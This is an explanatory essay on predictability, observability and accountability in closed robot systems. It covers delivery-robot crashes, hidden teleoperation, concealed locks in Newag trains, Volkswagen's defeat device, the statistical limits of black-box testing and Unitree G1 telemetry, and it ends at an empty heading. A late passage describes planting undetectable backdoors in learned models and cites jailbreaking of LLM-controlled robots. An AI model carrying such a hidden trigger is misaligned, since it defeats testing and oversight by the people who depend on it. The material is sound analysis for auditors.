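# Predictable, Observable and Accountable Robots, and Hidden Behaviour in Closed Systems

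## What makes a robot predictable, observable and accountable

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes a response and moves. For decades, most robots repeated fixed motions behind factory fences. Robots now also carry meals along city pavements and drive taxis, and makers have begun selling humanoids for private homes, so people who never bought a robot share space with them. The maker usually owns the software, and only the maker can read it. When a robot behaves oddly, its owner, a passer-by, an accident investigator or a regulator mostly has to ask the maker what happened and trust the answer.

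A robot stack consists of the hardware and software layers that turn a robot's sensor readings into movement, including any cloud services. In a closed vendor stack, only the maker can read or change the code, models, logs or data traffic. Whether makers should have to open some of this, and to whom, depends on what opening it would reveal.

### One decision, layer by layer

On September 12, 2025, Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy, was riding a mobility scooter in West Hollywood when a delivery robot kept swerving into his path and then braked suddenly, so that the scooter ran into it. Chaney's phone video drew more than 26 million views in under two weeks, according to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025). The robot belonged to Serve Robotics, a Californian company that has published enough about how its robots work to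 trace what happens when a person gets in front of one. These accounts date mostly from 2026, however, and the software may have been different in 2025.

Streeter (2026), Serve's head of safety, lists the robot's sensors in *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* as cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), GPS and a unit that registers the robot's own motion. Anyone can see the lenses, but the maker keeps the recordings. Perception software turns the sensor readings into objects with positions and likely paths, such as an adult on a scooter two metres ahead, moving left. Serve uses learned models for this, which are neural networks that engineers train on examples instead of programming line by line. A maker normally withholds the weights (the network's trained numbers), the training data and the error rates, such as how often the network fails to recognise a wheelchair.

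Planning software decides whether the robot responds by carrying on, slowing down, going round or stopping. Serve's engineers used to write the navigation logic by hand, according to Reuters' *Serve Robotics lance un modèle d'IA pour des robots plus rapides*. The company has since announced a learned model, built on data from its fleet of more than 2,000 robots, that estimates what nearby people intend and adjusts the route. Serve says the model has cut human interventions by a third and raised speeds in crowded places by more than 50%. Companies usually keep both hand-written rules and learned weights closed to outsiders.

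Motor control converts the chosen path into commands for wheels and brakes. Outsiders can check this layer more easily than most others. Streeter puts the braking rate at roughly half the acceleration of gravity, so a robot moving at a walking pace of 1.4 metres a second should stop within about 20 centimetres once the brakes engage. Anyone with a camera and a tape measure could confirm this. But the firmware, the software stored in the device that runs its hardware, is typically closed. A safety controller can overrule the rest of the system. Serve's is a set of fixed, physics-based rules that keep the robot within limits whatever the learned models output. Streeter does not give those limits, such as how near a person must come before the robot halts.

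A robot that registers an impact, or a spot it cannot cross, sends an alert through the cloud to a remote supervisor, who can guide it. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, told Korosec in *Serve Robotics launches new business to become the AWS for robots* that robots generally need such a link to collect data or handle exceptions. Serve Robotics' *Our commitments to accessibility* describes lights and sounds that indicate a robot's position and direction, but none that indicates when a supervisor has taken over.

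The maker can also change a robot's software remotely, through an over-the-air update. After a Serve robot went through the glass of a Chicago bus shelter in March 2026, the company changed the software so that its robots slow down near shelters, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026). The change was sensible, but people who had learned the robots' behaviour by watching them now had outdated information, and makers rarely have to publish what an update changed.

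Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy in robots that run on large AI models, write much the same chain as functions:

- perception turns the state of the world into an observation, o = P(s);
- planning takes an instruction u and the observations so far and returns a plan, p = G(u, o);
- a policy maps observations and plan to an action, a = Π(o, p);
- a controller combines the action with the current state of the robot's body, x, to get motor commands, c = K(a, x);
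- the hardware executes them, which gives the next bodily state, x′ = E(x, c).

The outside infrastructure and the software that passes messages between the parts complete the model. Someone on the pavement sees only the scene and the robot's movement. The observation, plan, action and command are all internal, and many different internal sequences can lead to the same swerve. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, point out that an early mistake alters the inputs to every later stage, so the layer that visibly fails may not be the one at fault.

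The robot's movement looked intentional to Chaney. After reviewing the incident, Serve said its system for predicting where pedestrians are heading, which is meant to help the robot yield, had instead put the robot in the way. Serve said the sudden stop was a fail-safe response to a person close by. If so, the prediction failed, the safety layer worked as designed, and together they caused the scooter to hit the robot. Serve's account may well be right, but a missed detection or a clumsy remote supervisor could have produced much the same video.

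### Three properties that come apart

A robot is predictable if someone can state correctly in advance what it will do in a given situation. It is observable if someone outside can read its internal state and decisions, live or from records. It is accountable if someone can trace its actions to a cause and to a person or company that must answer for them.

An old factory arm that replays one programmed path is about as predictable as a machine can be, even if it keeps no log and nobody can find the firm that programmed it. Other robots run on a learned policy, a neural network trained on data to choose the robot's actions. If the maker of such a robot published every weight and logged every decision, anyone could observe the robot, but people might still be unable to predict what it would do at an unfamiliar crossing. The logs alone also wouldn't be enough to determine whether the maker,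 the owner or a parts supplier has to pay for any damage.

A robot can be accountable without being predictable or observable. Two days after the Serve crash in Chicago, a robot from a rival company, Coco Robotics, hit a different bus shelter. Coco's head of government relations, Carl Hansen, blamed dull light and a remote operator who had steered through the shelter to avoid a post. Bystanders could not have predicted this or detected it by looking at the robot. Within weeks, though, they knew which company was responsible for the robot and what cause it gave. The city also had some leverage, because its trial programme ends in May 2027 unless the council acts. But Coco identified the cause itself, so it is unclear how far its explanation can be trusted.

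It also matters who can predict the robot's behaviour. In Arizona, a delivery robot stopped in the middle of an armed police operation and stayed until it was over, although officers told it to leave, and they had to change their plan for entering a house. The company replied that the robot had behaved as planned by stopping and waiting safely, according to Mediafax's *Un robot de livrări a refuzat să părăsească zona*. On that account, the robot's engineers could predict what it would do, but the people next to it, who needed to know, could not.

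The policy terms transparency, explainability and auditability also need separating. Farooq and Iqbal (2025), in *Towards Transparent Ethical AI*, use "transparency" broadly, to cover open algorithms, clear statements of a system's functions and limits, live insight into its decisions, and disclosure of the ethical principles behind its design. Narrower definitions are easier to work with: transparency is what the maker discloses, explainability is whether anyone can give a reason for a particular action that a person can follow, and auditability is how far someone independent of the maker can check claims about the machine. Serve's explanation of the West Hollywood collision was not an audit, because it came from the maker. A company that published a network's weights would be transparent but might still be unable to explain what the network did. Audits are possible even without explanations.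 For systems that nobody can fully interpret, *Transparent, Explainable, and Accountable AI for Robotics* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) suggests certification before deployment and audits that compare inputs with outputs. It leaves open whether such methods would satisfy the law.

### Four kinds of hidden behaviour

Hidden behaviour is anything a machine does, or would do under some condition, that the people affected do not know about and cannot easily find out. The clearest kind is a concealed function, which is code that acts on a trigger the owner does not know about. For example, a software lock might disable the machine on a certain date.

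An undisclosed data flow can be harder to identify. Serve tells the public that its robots collect only the data they need to get around safely. Serve Robotics' *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to investors, lists the unproven nature of the company's "video and LiDAR licensing model" as a risk. Korosec reports that Serve now offers other firms a catalogue of data from its pavement robots for training AI models. These statements are compatible, since a company can collect data for navigation and license it afterwards. Serve has not kept the licensing business secret, but a pedestrian who read only the public assurance would not learn of it.

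A duty to disclose does little when not even the maker can read a robot's learned behaviour, because the maker has no secret to reveal. The maker has the weights, but these may be billions of numbers that do not translate into rules. Vijay Kumar, the dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, said after the Chicago crashes that millions of things can go wrong on a pavement and that developers find them very hard to predict. Testing the robot or checking it while it runs is more useful.

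The remaining kind is an undisclosed human operator. In teleoperation, a person controls or guides the robot from a distance, often wearing a virtual-reality headset and watching through the robot's cameras. People use it legitimately to cover for skills the robot lacks and to record sessions for training its learned policy. It becomes a problem when an audience mistakes the operator's skill for the robot's.

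Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, an account by a researcher who spent a year inside a robotics laboratory, describes a humanoid that hugged a conference speaker at his request while an operator hidden from the audience controlled its every movement with a headset and a remote. At a robot race, two engineers held up a frame to catch a humanoid while two others steered it by keyboard and remote. The camera operator kept all four out of the shot. At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus robots poured drinks and chatted with guests. People remotely controlled part of this, which Elon Musk did not mention on stage, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report on home robots.

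The same report describes a maker that does the opposite. 1X, an American company with Norwegian roots, sells a home humanoid called Neo for $20,000 and advertises the remote worker as a feature. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* recounts that the Wall Street Journal spent a day with Neo in October 2025 and the robot completed no task on its own. With a person controlling it, Neo took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing. An owner who wants help with an unfamiliar chore schedules a session, then approves the 1X employee's connection by voice or phone. Rings of light at the robot's ears change colour while the employee is connected. 1X promises to blur people in the picture and to respect rooms the owner marks as off limits, but blurring people does not hide other private information, such as letters on the kitchen table.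 The owner knows when an operator is connected, but a dinner guest who does not know what the coloured rings mean may not.

Most promotional videos fall between Tesla's stage demonstration and 1X's manual in how much they disclose. *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), from the small independent site Token Runner, looked at ten videos from six makers. In three, all from Figure, the maker stated that the robot was acting autonomously; one had partial labels, five had none, and one went unchecked. None indicated when a person was steering. Ten videos is a small sample, and a missing label does not mean a hidden operator. *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants judged whether videos contained teleoperated behaviour, some with a disclosure and some without. The disclosure raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage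 points overall, and the gain was 6.2 points larger for videos with teleoperation than for those without. Labels therefore help most when a video contains teleoperation, but they are not enough on their own.

A hidden operator makes a robot less predictable, less observable and less accountable. People who watched the hug learned nothing about what the robot would do alone. They could not see who was in control, and if the robot had crushed a rib, they would have blamed the wrong party. Sometimes people discover that a robot depends on a remote operator only when the connection fails. At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, a humanoid fell onto its back and thrashed its limbs after its remote connection reportedly failed, and its operators struggled to switch it off, according to NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026).

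### How much an outsider can see

Security researchers grade access to a system coarsely. Gong and colleagues, for example, use four levels: none, black-box, grey-box and white-box. When investigating a robot, it helps to be more specific about what the outsider can access. For the West Hollywood collision, the levels would be roughly as follows.

| Access | What it could show | What would stay uncertain |
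|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The swerves and the stop; whether a staged repeat brings them back | Which layer caused them; whether an update has since changed the software |
| Logs | What the sensors registered, what path the planner chose, whether a supervisor was steering | Whether the log is complete; why the network gave that output |
| Documents and interviews | What the designers intended, which tests they ran, which faults they knew about | Whether the robot on the street matched the documents |
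| Source code and model weights | The written rules; how the software responds when investigators replay the recorded moment | Whether this version was running that day; what a large network will do elsewhere |

These are not levels that each include the ones below. An investigator with all of Serve's source code but no log could not say what the lidar registered on September 12. Logs are probably more useful than code for assigning blame after an accident, which is why the ethical black box has been proposed to record what a robot sensed, decided and did. Code is probably more useful for finding a concealed function, because a lock that has not yet triggered may leave nothing in the log.

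### The argument for a requirement, and the objections

The general case for making transparency compulsory runs in four steps.

1. Robots in shared places expose people who never agreed to it. A buyer can read the manual and decline. Chaney, in his own account, just wanted to get from one place to another in a public space.
2. Preventing the next accident, and blaming the right party for the last one, both require someone to reconstruct what happened. The two Chicago crashes looked alike: a robot, a bus shelter, broken glass. In Serve's account three sensors had failed at once, and the remedy was new software. In Coco's a person had made a bad call, and the remedy was operator training. Anyone who mixed them up would have fixed the wrong thing.
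3. The material for that reconstruction sits with the maker, which has reasons to hold it back. Serve's investor report names product liability claims, operating restrictions over disability access, and the protection of intellectual property as business risks, and a frank incident file could feed all of them.
4. Voluntary disclosure will therefore be thinnest where it would hurt the maker most, and only a requirement can fill the gap.

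Wachter and colleagues add a reason to cover robots and other automated systems together. A security robot and predictive policing software both identify threats by automated processing, so people have the same interest in understanding either. They also noticed that Europe's data protection safeguards applied only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so keeping a human in the loop, as cautious makers tend to want, could leave a robot less accountable than a fully automatic one. This gap matters in practice because some robots have remote supervisors.

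The last step of the argument is the weakest. Serve and Coco both gave unflattering causes for their crashes, apparently without being compelled to, but neither offered a way to check its account. The argument therefore supports giving someone independent access more strongly than it supports publishing everything, and several of the objections apply mainly to publication.

The most obvious reason to keep a system closed is to protect trade secrets, since much of a robotics company's value lies in its weights and data, which a rival could copy. Giving a regulator confidential access would partly address this concern, if the regulator has staff who can understand what they receive. Security is a related reason. Farooq and Iqbal warn that detailed explanations of how a system decides could help people manipulate it, and Gong and colleagues cite work in which researchers got robots controlled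 by language models to carry out harmful actions. But secrecy also keeps out people who would find and report such flaws. Privacy can be a reason to withhold records too, because the video that would show whether a robot was at fault also shows everyone else it passed.

Recording and explaining also cost money, because they take computing power and engineers' time, and Serve lost $49 million in the first quarter of 2026 on revenue of $3 million. Some engineers also expect performance to suffer, because they think the most accurate models are the hardest to interpret, though Farooq and Iqbal note that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes this. Wachter and colleagues worry that rules could be drafted so broadly that they hamper innovation, or so narrowly that they protect nobody.

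The last objection is that good results are enough, whatever goes on inside the system. Hansen made this argument on Coco's behalf, citing the company's own count of more than a million miles of deliveries and one incident of this kind.

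## The Newag trains: a dispute over hidden locks, and the limits of testing

Hansen's defence of Coco works only if its robots keep meeting the conditions they met during those million miles. A dispute over Polish commuter trains shows why that matters. These trains are not robots, since a driver decides when they move and the rails fix their route. But a computer sits between the driver's controls and the motors, and the railway that owned the trains could not read its program. Few disputes about hidden functions in a closed machine have left such a detailed public record. Outsiders copied and reverse-engineered the software, the maker published a dated reply, and the two sides have gone to court.

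### Trains that would not start

In September 2021 Koleje Dolnośląskie, the regional railway of Lower Silesia, hired an independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), to overhaul eleven Impuls trains that had each run about a million kilometres. Newag, the Polish company that built the trains, had also bid for the work. BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023) reports that SPS bid about $5.5 million and Newag about $750,000 more.

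SPS took the first train apart, had the parts checked and put everything back together, following some 20,000 pages of Newag's instructions. In spring 2022 the train would not start. The on-board computer showed it as ready to run, but the inverters, which feed the motors, supplied no voltage. A second train came out of its overhaul in the same state. Workers then coupled a working train to one of the dead trains to tow it, and the working train stopped too, for reasons BadCyber could not explain. A workshop in Szczecin had similar trouble with another Impuls. With its six longest trains out of service, the railway cut its timetable, and passengers crowded into shorter trains. Newag said that a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the instructions did not mention it.

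The two sides disagree about how much Newag helped. BadCyber says Newag refused to help. According to Newag's *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* (2025) ("Are Polish railways safe?"), the company offered the railway a diagnosis in April 2022, asked SPS for missing paperwork, and in May asked SPS to bring a train to its plant in Nowy Sącz. SPS replied that it could not move the train because it had asked for a court expert to inspect the trains as evidence.

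SPS eventually searched the web for Polish hackers and found Dragon Sector, a team with a record of winning hacking contests. Michał Kowalczyk, Sergiusz Bazański and Jakub Stępniewicz took the job. They copied the software and stored data from on-board computers, some in trains that ran and some in trains that should have run but didn't. Then they began reverse engineering the program, working out what it did without the source code. Almost every train had a different version, so most differences between two copies were irrelevant. Gradually the team picked out stored values that were set in one train and zero in another. By then the railway was about to cancel SPS's contract. The first train started at 8:42 one morning, less than an hour before the railway's representatives were due at the workshop at 9:30.

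### The conditions in the software

Getting a train to move did not explain why it had stopped. Over the following months the team found several conditions in different versions of the software, any of which could disable a train or make it show a fault:

- **Place.** A train that spent at least ten days inside one of several small areas on the map would no longer run. The areas matched workshops that could service the trains, including one belonging to Pesa, a rival manufacturer. One area covered Newag's own plant, but there the program required an extra setting, presumably so that somebody could test the lock.
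- **Standing time.** A train could lock after 21 days without moving, which is easy to reach during a long overhaul.
- **Distance.** One train had an instruction to break down after a million kilometres, when the overhaul falls due.
- **Parts.** Replacing a certain component could block the train, because the program checked its serial number.
- **Date.** One train refused to run on November 21, 2022, and displayed a compressor fault, although mechanics found nothing wrong with the compressor.

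The date condition contained a mistake. It triggered if the day was 21 or later, the month 11 or later, and the year 2021 or later. The train had been due for servicing in November 2021, so whoever wrote the condition probably meant it to stop the train from then on. But it compared the three numbers separately, so it was true only from the 21st to the end of November and December each year. In 2021 the train went into the workshop early and came back in January, when the month was 1, and nobody noticed the condition for almost another year.

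One trainset also carried a device labelled as a data converter, which received the lock's status from the on-board computer and was connected to a mobile-phone modem. Nothing else stopped working when the team removed it. Bazański, under his online name q3k, wrote that such equipment in some cases appeared able to lock a train remotely. If so, the trains had an undisclosed data flow as well as a concealed function.

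The team eventually examined 29 trains and found undocumented functions in 24 of them. The trains belonged to ten operators, according to Rollingstock World's *Newaggate antitrust and law enforcement authorities to investigate the case*. Poor servicing cannot explain a control program that contains the map coordinates of competitors' workshops, though it might explain a train that stops working. Woźniak reports in *Newag admits* that CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, considered the findings trustworthy. It is harder to establish who put the locks there, because a program copied from a train does not show who wrote it.

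### Newag's answers

Newag denies ever installing anything meant to cause breakdowns or keep competitors from servicing its trains. It says it had no motive, since servicing makes up about 5% of its business and breakdowns would damage the reliability figures (99% for the Impuls, by its own count) that help it sell new trains. This argument isn't very persuasive, because Newag had just lost a contract worth more than $6 million to SPS. A lock that engaged mainly in other companies' workshops would also tend to make those workshops look incompetent, and it would barely affect the fleet's average reliability.

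Newag's argument about licences is stronger. The company notes that Polish rules list five other kinds of documentation besides the maintenance manual, and that heavier overhauls also require access to suitable software. It says the railway never bought a licence for the control software and SPS never asked for one. SPS may well have taken on the job without securing everything it needed. That could explain why a workshop failed to set a train up properly, but not why the program checked where the train was parked.

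Newag has also suggested that somebody else tampered with the trains. It argued in 2023 that it had no physical access to them after delivery and that the control software works without an internet connection. In April 2024 its spokesman told Woźniak that the source code contained no locking function, and passed on a "theory" that the hackers had changed software they did not understand. But according to BadCyber, the trains stopped before SPS hired the hackers, and Newag's lawsuit later stated that the hackers had installed no modified software. An unknown third party could still be responsible, but it would have had to plant locks aimed at several of Newag's competitors, in trains running all over Poland, for no obvious benefit.

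A copyright warning on the driver's display is the evidence that ties the locks most closely to Newag. Newag cites the warning as proof that the hackers knew they were infringing its rights. According to Woźniak, it seems to have appeared when a train was moving despite having stood still for more than 21 days, the same threshold as in the lock. A separate system controls the display, so whoever programmed the warning apparently knew about the lock's condition. q3k says the warnings arrived with a Newag update. When Woźniak asked what triggered them, Newag replied that it did not know, because it was not the author. Installation records could help settle this.

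In May 2026 Newag said that an independent expert from a scientific institution had audited the software and had not confirmed the mechanisms, according to wPolityce's *Newag vs. Matysiak. Gigant zabrał głos ws. immunitetu posłanki*. Newag, which commissioned the audit, did not name the expert in its statement or specify which copies of the software the expert examined. The second omission matters more because the source code on Newag's servers could lack the mechanisms even if the programs on the trains contained them. A court-appointed expert could compile Newag's source code, compare the result with programs taken from several trains, and check who had installed each version.

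### The courts and the authorities

All the proceedings were still open according to the latest reports, from spring 2026. *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) reported that Newag had sued SPS and Dragon Sector in Warsaw by July 2024, alleging defamation and copyright infringement. At the first hearing, that August, the judge refused Newag's request to close the trial to the public. Newag was then seeking almost 6 million złotys (about €1.4 million). By March 2026 the claim exceeded 6.4 million, and a separate suit in Gdańsk, mainly over harm to Newag's reputation, sought more than 5.1 million, according to Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła*. Newag is suing individual members of the team as well as the workshop. In May it said it was still pursuing the cases.

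SPS complained to the competition office in July 2022. Newag says the office declined to open a case and treated the matter as a civil dispute over access to the control system. The office opened an inquiry on December 7, 2023, two days after the researchers presented their work at a Warsaw conference. In March 2026, Spider's Web still described the inquiry as an explanatory proceeding, a fact-finding stage, and reported no decision.

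Newag has also complained to prosecutors. In June 2022 it reported suspected tampering with a train's distance reading, and in April 2023 it notified the domestic security agency and military counterintelligence of interference with the control system. By December 2023 prosecutors in Kraków were looking into the allegations against Newag. The company says the investigation into the breakdowns continues and none of its employees has been charged, according to Do Rzeczy's *Polska firma chce odebrania immunitetu poseł Matysiak*.

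The rail regulator did not get involved in the dispute. According to Radio Kraków's *Nie cichnie afera wokół firmy NEWAG*, its spokesman said that the trains met European requirements and that servicing terms were a matter for the purchase contract. The trains could apparently satisfy the rules for entering service without anyone having to check for hidden locks.

Newag also brought a civil suit against Paulina Matysiak, a member of parliament who raised the affair in the chamber and in committee. A court in Tarnów rejected the suit because of her parliamentary immunity, according to wPolityce's *Chcą odebrać immunitet Matysiak!*. Newag then asked parliament to lift her immunity. The responsible committee called off its session on the request in May 2026 and was expected to take up the request again.

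### The legal risk of looking inside

Reverse engineering a product normally involves copying its software and decompiling it, which means translating the machine code into a form people can read. Both acts can infringe copyright. In 2021 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Top System*, a Belgian case, that a lawful purchaser of a program may decompile it to correct errors, even if the correction consists of disabling a function.

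Newag disputes that this covers the trains. It argues that neither the railway, nor SPS, nor the hackers lawfully held the control software, because none of them had a licence. A court might disagree, since the railway had bought trains that cannot move without that software. Newag also argues that Dragon Sector corrected no error. The team changed stored data but not the program, so in Newag's view it made no repair and had no need to decompile anything.

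Accepting this second argument would penalise the researchers for being careful. Woźniak explains that the team avoided modifying the program because a modified version would have needed certification before the trains could legally return to the tracks. When modifying the program was the only way to deal with a lock, as with the date rule, they left the train unfixed. The argument also leaves out a necessary step, because nobody could have known which stored data mattered without first reading the program that used it.

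Even if the researchers win, they will have spent years defending themselves against claims totalling more than 11.5 million złotys. Krzysztof Izdebski, a lawyer at the Stefan Batory Foundation, told Woźniak that the case might be a SLAPP, a lawsuit intended to discourage public debate. Newag is entitled to defend its reputation against an accusation of sabotage, which would be very damaging if false. But it also asked the security agency to put everyone who attended the conference talk under special surveillance, which is hard to describe as protecting a copyright.

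American law creates a similar risk. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids breaking the technical locks on copyrighted software, and Spider's Web notes that the tractor maker John Deere used it for years against independent repairers. Since 2015 US officials have granted exemptions for vehicle repair and good-faith security research, but these must be renewed every three years.

To avoid the problem, Woźniak proposes requiring publicly funded machines to come with open source code, or at least with full documentation and a licence to modify the software. SPS could then have looked for the locks without hiring hackers. By contrast, European rights to product data mostly cover a machine's readings rather than its program. Even with open source code, a buyer would still need to confirm that it matched the program on the train.

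### Volkswagen and the official test

The US Environmental Protection Agency opposed one of the exemptions in July 2015 because it feared that owners who accessed their cars' software would raise emissions. Two months later, it accused Volkswagen of using software that raised its cars' emissions.

The discovery began with road tests in the first half of 2013, when researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. They published the results in May 2014. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on its test routes, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed the standard laboratory test, in which a car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds.

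The measurements revealed a discrepancy but not its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and recalled cars for a fix that did little. It admitted the deception only in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its next diesel models without an adequate explanation. The agency's notice of violation, dated September 18, covered about 482,000 cars sold in the United States. It described software that recognised an official test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The full emissions controls operated only when the software detected a test. In ordinary driving, emissions could reach 40 times the limit.

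Contag and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, worked out from the code how this functioned. The software compared the distance a car had covered since starting with the distances that official test cycles would produce. If the car departed from those profiles, the software treated it as being on the road. The team then built a tool to search for the same logic automatically, ran it on about 900 firmware images, and detected a potential defeat device in more than 400 of them, spanning eight years. They also found a simpler device in a Fiat Chrysler car, which depended on the time since the engine started. A timer was enough because a standard European test took just under 20 minutes.

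Volkswagen admitted that the hidden code in its cars was its own, while Newag still disputes who wrote the code in its trains. The triggers also had opposite effects. Volkswagen's cars lowered their emissions when they detected a test, while the trains ran normally until they had spent long enough in a competitor's workshop. Ordinary acceptance tests would have missed both the excess emissions and the locks.

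### What a clean test record can establish

Black-box testing means judging a system only by its outputs for chosen inputs. Suppose a machine fails with probability f in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − f)ⁿ. To find the largest f that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

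For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, which gives f ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After a thousand train starts without a failure, the limit would be 0.3% per start.

Ruling out rare failures therefore takes an enormous number of trials. Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse, its maker would need about 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 0.0000000109). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

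A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If Coco's count is accurate, its record of one bus shelter crash in a million miles is compatible with a true rate as high as about one such crash every 210,000 miles.

All of this assumes that the trials resemble the conditions the machine will face later. A hidden trigger breaks that assumption. If each independent test has probability p of meeting the trigger, the chance that n tests all miss it is

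(1 − p)ⁿ.

The faulty date rule, for example, applies on 21 days of the year, so a start on a randomly chosen day has a 21/365 chance, or about 5.8%, of triggering it. Ten such tests would miss it 55% of the time, and fifty, which is still a manageable number, would miss it about 5% of the time. But if the tester starts the train only on the first of every month, p is 0 and no number of tests will find the rule. Tests before November 21, 2021 would also have missed it, however many there were.

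After a thousand starts without a failure, all on the first of the month, the rule of three would still give an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate. That limit would be correct for starts on the first of the month, but the failure rate in late November would be 100%.

Random testing works less well for the workshop lock, because a tester who did not know the locations would have to leave a train standing for ten days in each candidate place. Trying a thousand places with one train would take 27 years. In Volkswagen's case, regulators could have repeated the official test forever without detecting the software, because it responded to the test itself. The university researchers succeeded because they changed the conditions, which raised p from 0 to nearly 1 in a few drives.

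Black-box tests are more useful when they are varied, unannounced and close to ordinary use, but they can only cover conditions that somebody thinks to try. Reading the code reduces the guesswork. Once an investigator has found a rule triggered by a ten-day stay at a particular place, one test with those values is enough to confirm it. Outsiders can also examine firmware and network traffic to look for functions that nobody has triggered yet, as researchers have done with the Unitree G1 humanoid.

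Robots that run on a learned policy are harder to check in this way, because a trigger may be hidden in the weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a trigger that no feasible amount of black-box testing will find. Even a tester who could query both the altered model and a clean copy could not find an input on which they differed.

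## The Unitree G1: what outsiders could and could not verify

Data leaving a robot should be easier to detect than a trigger hidden in a learned policy, because the data has to cross a network that the owner usually controls. In September 2025 a security company tested this on the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid. It took a G1 apart, read its files and recorded what it sent. The robot sent data about its condition to remote servers every five minutes, and the company found no notice informing the owner. In many later accounts, the robot also sent sound and pictures, but the published evidence does not show this.

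The G1 is 132 centimetres tall and weighs 35 kilograms. Unitree advertises the basic model at $13,500, before tax and shipping, with a depth camera, a lidar, four microphones and over-the-air updates. Only the EDU version lets buyers develop their own software. MIT bought one in December 2025 and recorded a quote of $60,000.

Unitree sold 5,632 humanoids of all models from 2023 to 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). Universities, research institutions and individual developers accounted for 74% of its humanoid sales in 2025, according to Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026). The typical owner therefore knows far more about software than most future buyers of home robots, and should be much better able to check a robot.

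### How Alias Robotics examined the robot

The company was Alias Robotics, which sells security for robots. Its founder, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, published the details in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) and a shorter account in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025). Alias worked on a robot of its own and combined four methods:

- **Teardown.** Alias opened the chest and identified the processor, memory, radio and connectors.
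- **File analysis.** It copied the robot's file system and studied the programs and settings stored there.
- **Observation of running services.** It recorded which programs started, in what order, and which outside connections they held open.
- **Traffic capture.** It recorded what the robot sent to remote servers.

These methods support different conclusions. A camera in the head means the robot can record pictures, and streaming software in its files means it could send them somewhere. Showing that it did send them requires evidence from its network traffic.

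The robot encrypts its messages to the servers, so someone monitoring the router could see their destination, timing and size, but not their contents. Mayoral-Vilches had deep access to the robot's software and could record the messages before encryption. He did so for ten minutes on September 9, 2025.

### What left the robot

Two of the robot's programs connected to two remote servers within five seconds of starting up. One program reported the robot's condition and the other handled software updates. A stored setting fixed the reporting interval at 300 seconds. Both programs reconnected automatically if the network dropped out.

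Each captured message was about 4.5 kilobytes of text. The example Mayoral-Vilches printed gives the voltage of individual battery cells, a charge of 44%, the tilt and heading of the body, and the position, temperature and voltage of the joint motors. It also lists the programs running and the load on the processor and memory. Mayoral-Vilches found no privacy policy, consent step or opt-out, and no light or sound to indicate that the robot was recording or transmitting. Unitree publishes a privacy policy for the app that controls its robot dogs, a different product.

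The robot transmitted motor readings, but it is less clear whether it also transmitted sound and pictures. In the shorter paper, Mayoral-Vilches concedes that his limited inspection of the telemetry could not confirm that sound or pictures were sent, but then lists audio, video and spatial data as "surveillance channels". The full report's opening summary omits this caveat and lists audio and visual data among the data transmitted.

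| Data | What Alias found on the robot | Shown in captured messages? |
|---|---|---|
| Battery, body orientation, joint motors | Live readings | Yes |
| Running programs, processor and memory load | Live readings | Yes |
| Sound | A voice program that kept the microphones open | No |
| Pictures | A camera stream and software able to send video to the cloud | No |
| Maps and location | Lidar scans, 3D maps and satellite positioning | No |
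| Conversations with the robot | A chat program connected to a third server | No |

The middle column alone is not evidence of spying. A robot needs cameras and lidar to avoid walking into things, and its programs have to pass this data to one another. Alias counted more than 40 such internal streams. The microphones have to stay open for the robot to respond to speech, and a maker might include video streaming to let owners watch through an app. But these features would also make secret recording easy to add.

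Much of the press coverage confuses the data the robot had with the data it sent. Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* reports that the captured samples showed audio, video and location data. The security firm Recorded Future (2026) wrote that researchers had demonstrated the covert removal of all three. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) was more careful, and described telemetry that "could potentially include" them.

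Alias Robotics added to the confusion in its marketing by listing "video from six cameras" among the data the G1 processed without authorisation. The full report mentions six video nodes, the entries through which a Linux computer reads video, and a single depth camera can create several of them.

### A data rate that does not add up

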